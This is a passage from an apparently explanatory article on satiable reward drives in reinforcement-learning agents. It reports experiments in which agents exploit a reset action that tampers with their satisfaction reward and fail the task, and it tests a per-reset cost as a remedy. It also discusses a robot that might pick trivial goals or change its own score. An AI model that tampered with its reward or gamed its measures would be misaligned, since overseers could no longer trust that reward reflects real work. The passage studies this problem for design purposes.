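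These agents used the reset on 6 to 27 percent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14 percent for a random choice among the seven actions, so they had not simply learned to press it all the time. Their behaviour overall stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent. Metoyer suggests that the agents already got most of the available satisfaction by acting almost randomly, and that the frequent rewards for resetting drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation.

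The satisfaction reward helped only when the agent could not tamper with it. With normalisation on and needs that grew by 1/160 per step, all 20 runs with the reward solved the task, compared with 11 without it. When the reset let the agent tamper with the reward, only one run solved the task.

A small price on the reset solved the problem. In the same setting, Metoyer subtracted a fixed cost each time the agent used it.

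| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the ideal agent stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds 0.0114. In real training, agents recovered at a penalty somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1, so the remedy worked better than expected. However, the designer must know which action to penalize, and an agent in a richer world might find a way to satisfy its needs that nobody had thought of.

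Agents could also get stuck without the reset. When needs grew quickly, some kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This was a poor strategy, since the other two needs kept growing. With normalisation on, it occurred in none of the 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, in 9 at 1/40 and in 18 at 1/30. In the second task, the habit did not last, and every run without the reset succeeded.

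A cap on reward does not determine what the agent does. Without discounting, agents that used the reset failed the task but collected 0.71 to 0.74 points of satisfaction per episode. This was nearly the same as the 0.56 to 0.74 points that agents collected in the settings where every run solved the task without the reset.

The experiments cover two small worlds and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. A better learner might solve the task even with a free reset, since solving it earns more total reward. The agents were also given a fixed task instead of setting their own goals, so their failures are evidence about satiable rewards, not about goal escalation.

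### Could a drive to practise be satisfied?

In an autotelic agent, the satiable drive could be a need to practise. One version would set a sufficient level of skill. Suppose a kitchen robot has to learn all 81 arrangements of the fruit, and success 95 percent of the time is enough. If cᵢ is its competence at arrangement i, the drive could be

Σ max(0, 0.95 − cᵢ).

A robot that starts with no skill has a drive of about 77, which falls to zero once it is good enough at every arrangement. It could still begin with one piece of fruit and work up to four, keeping the benefit of a curriculum that gets harder. If it later forgot a skill, the drive would rise and practice would resume. Like the limit on total learning progress, this works only if the list of goals stays fixed.

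Another version would let the need to practise return after each session, as hunger does after a meal. If the need grows by one session's worth each day and each session removes that amount, the robot practises about once a day. This slows the escalation but doesn't cap how hard the goals can eventually become, so the robot could be attempting much harder goals after ten years.

Metoyer's results suggest that a satiable drive might lack some of the benefits of curiosity. One experiment replaced all three needs with a single need to see new views and compared it with a standard novelty bonus. The agent with the bonus solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. The agent with the satiable need solved it in 11 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. Needs that grew back also gave no clear advantage in speed. The median number of steps to the first solution was about 283,000 for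 agents whose needs never returned, 312,000 at a growth rate of 1/160, and 222,000 at 1/640.

If any completed session counts as practice, a robot that chooses its own goals might choose a trivial one and satisfy its need to practice at once. Measuring its competence instead would be safer, as long as the robot cannot choose the test or change its score.

Engineers could test whether a satiable drive keeps the benefits of escalation by training three robots in the same kitchen for the same maximum time. The first would always choose goals by learning progress. The second would choose the same way but stop when its practice drive reached zero. The third would practise as much as the second, but on random goals. Before training, the engineers would write down a set of useful tasks and a set of much harder ones that nobody needs. If the satiable drive works, the second robot should do as well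 as the first and better than the third on the useful tasks, and spend less time and material than the first on the unnecessary ones.

The engineers would also have to check why the second robot stopped. They could do this with the test on fresh tasks described earlier. They could then raise the required success rate from 95 to 98 percent, which should make the robot practise again if it stopped because it had reached the old rate. Finally, they could repeat the experiment with an easy action that marks a skill as learned, and see whether the robot still practises.
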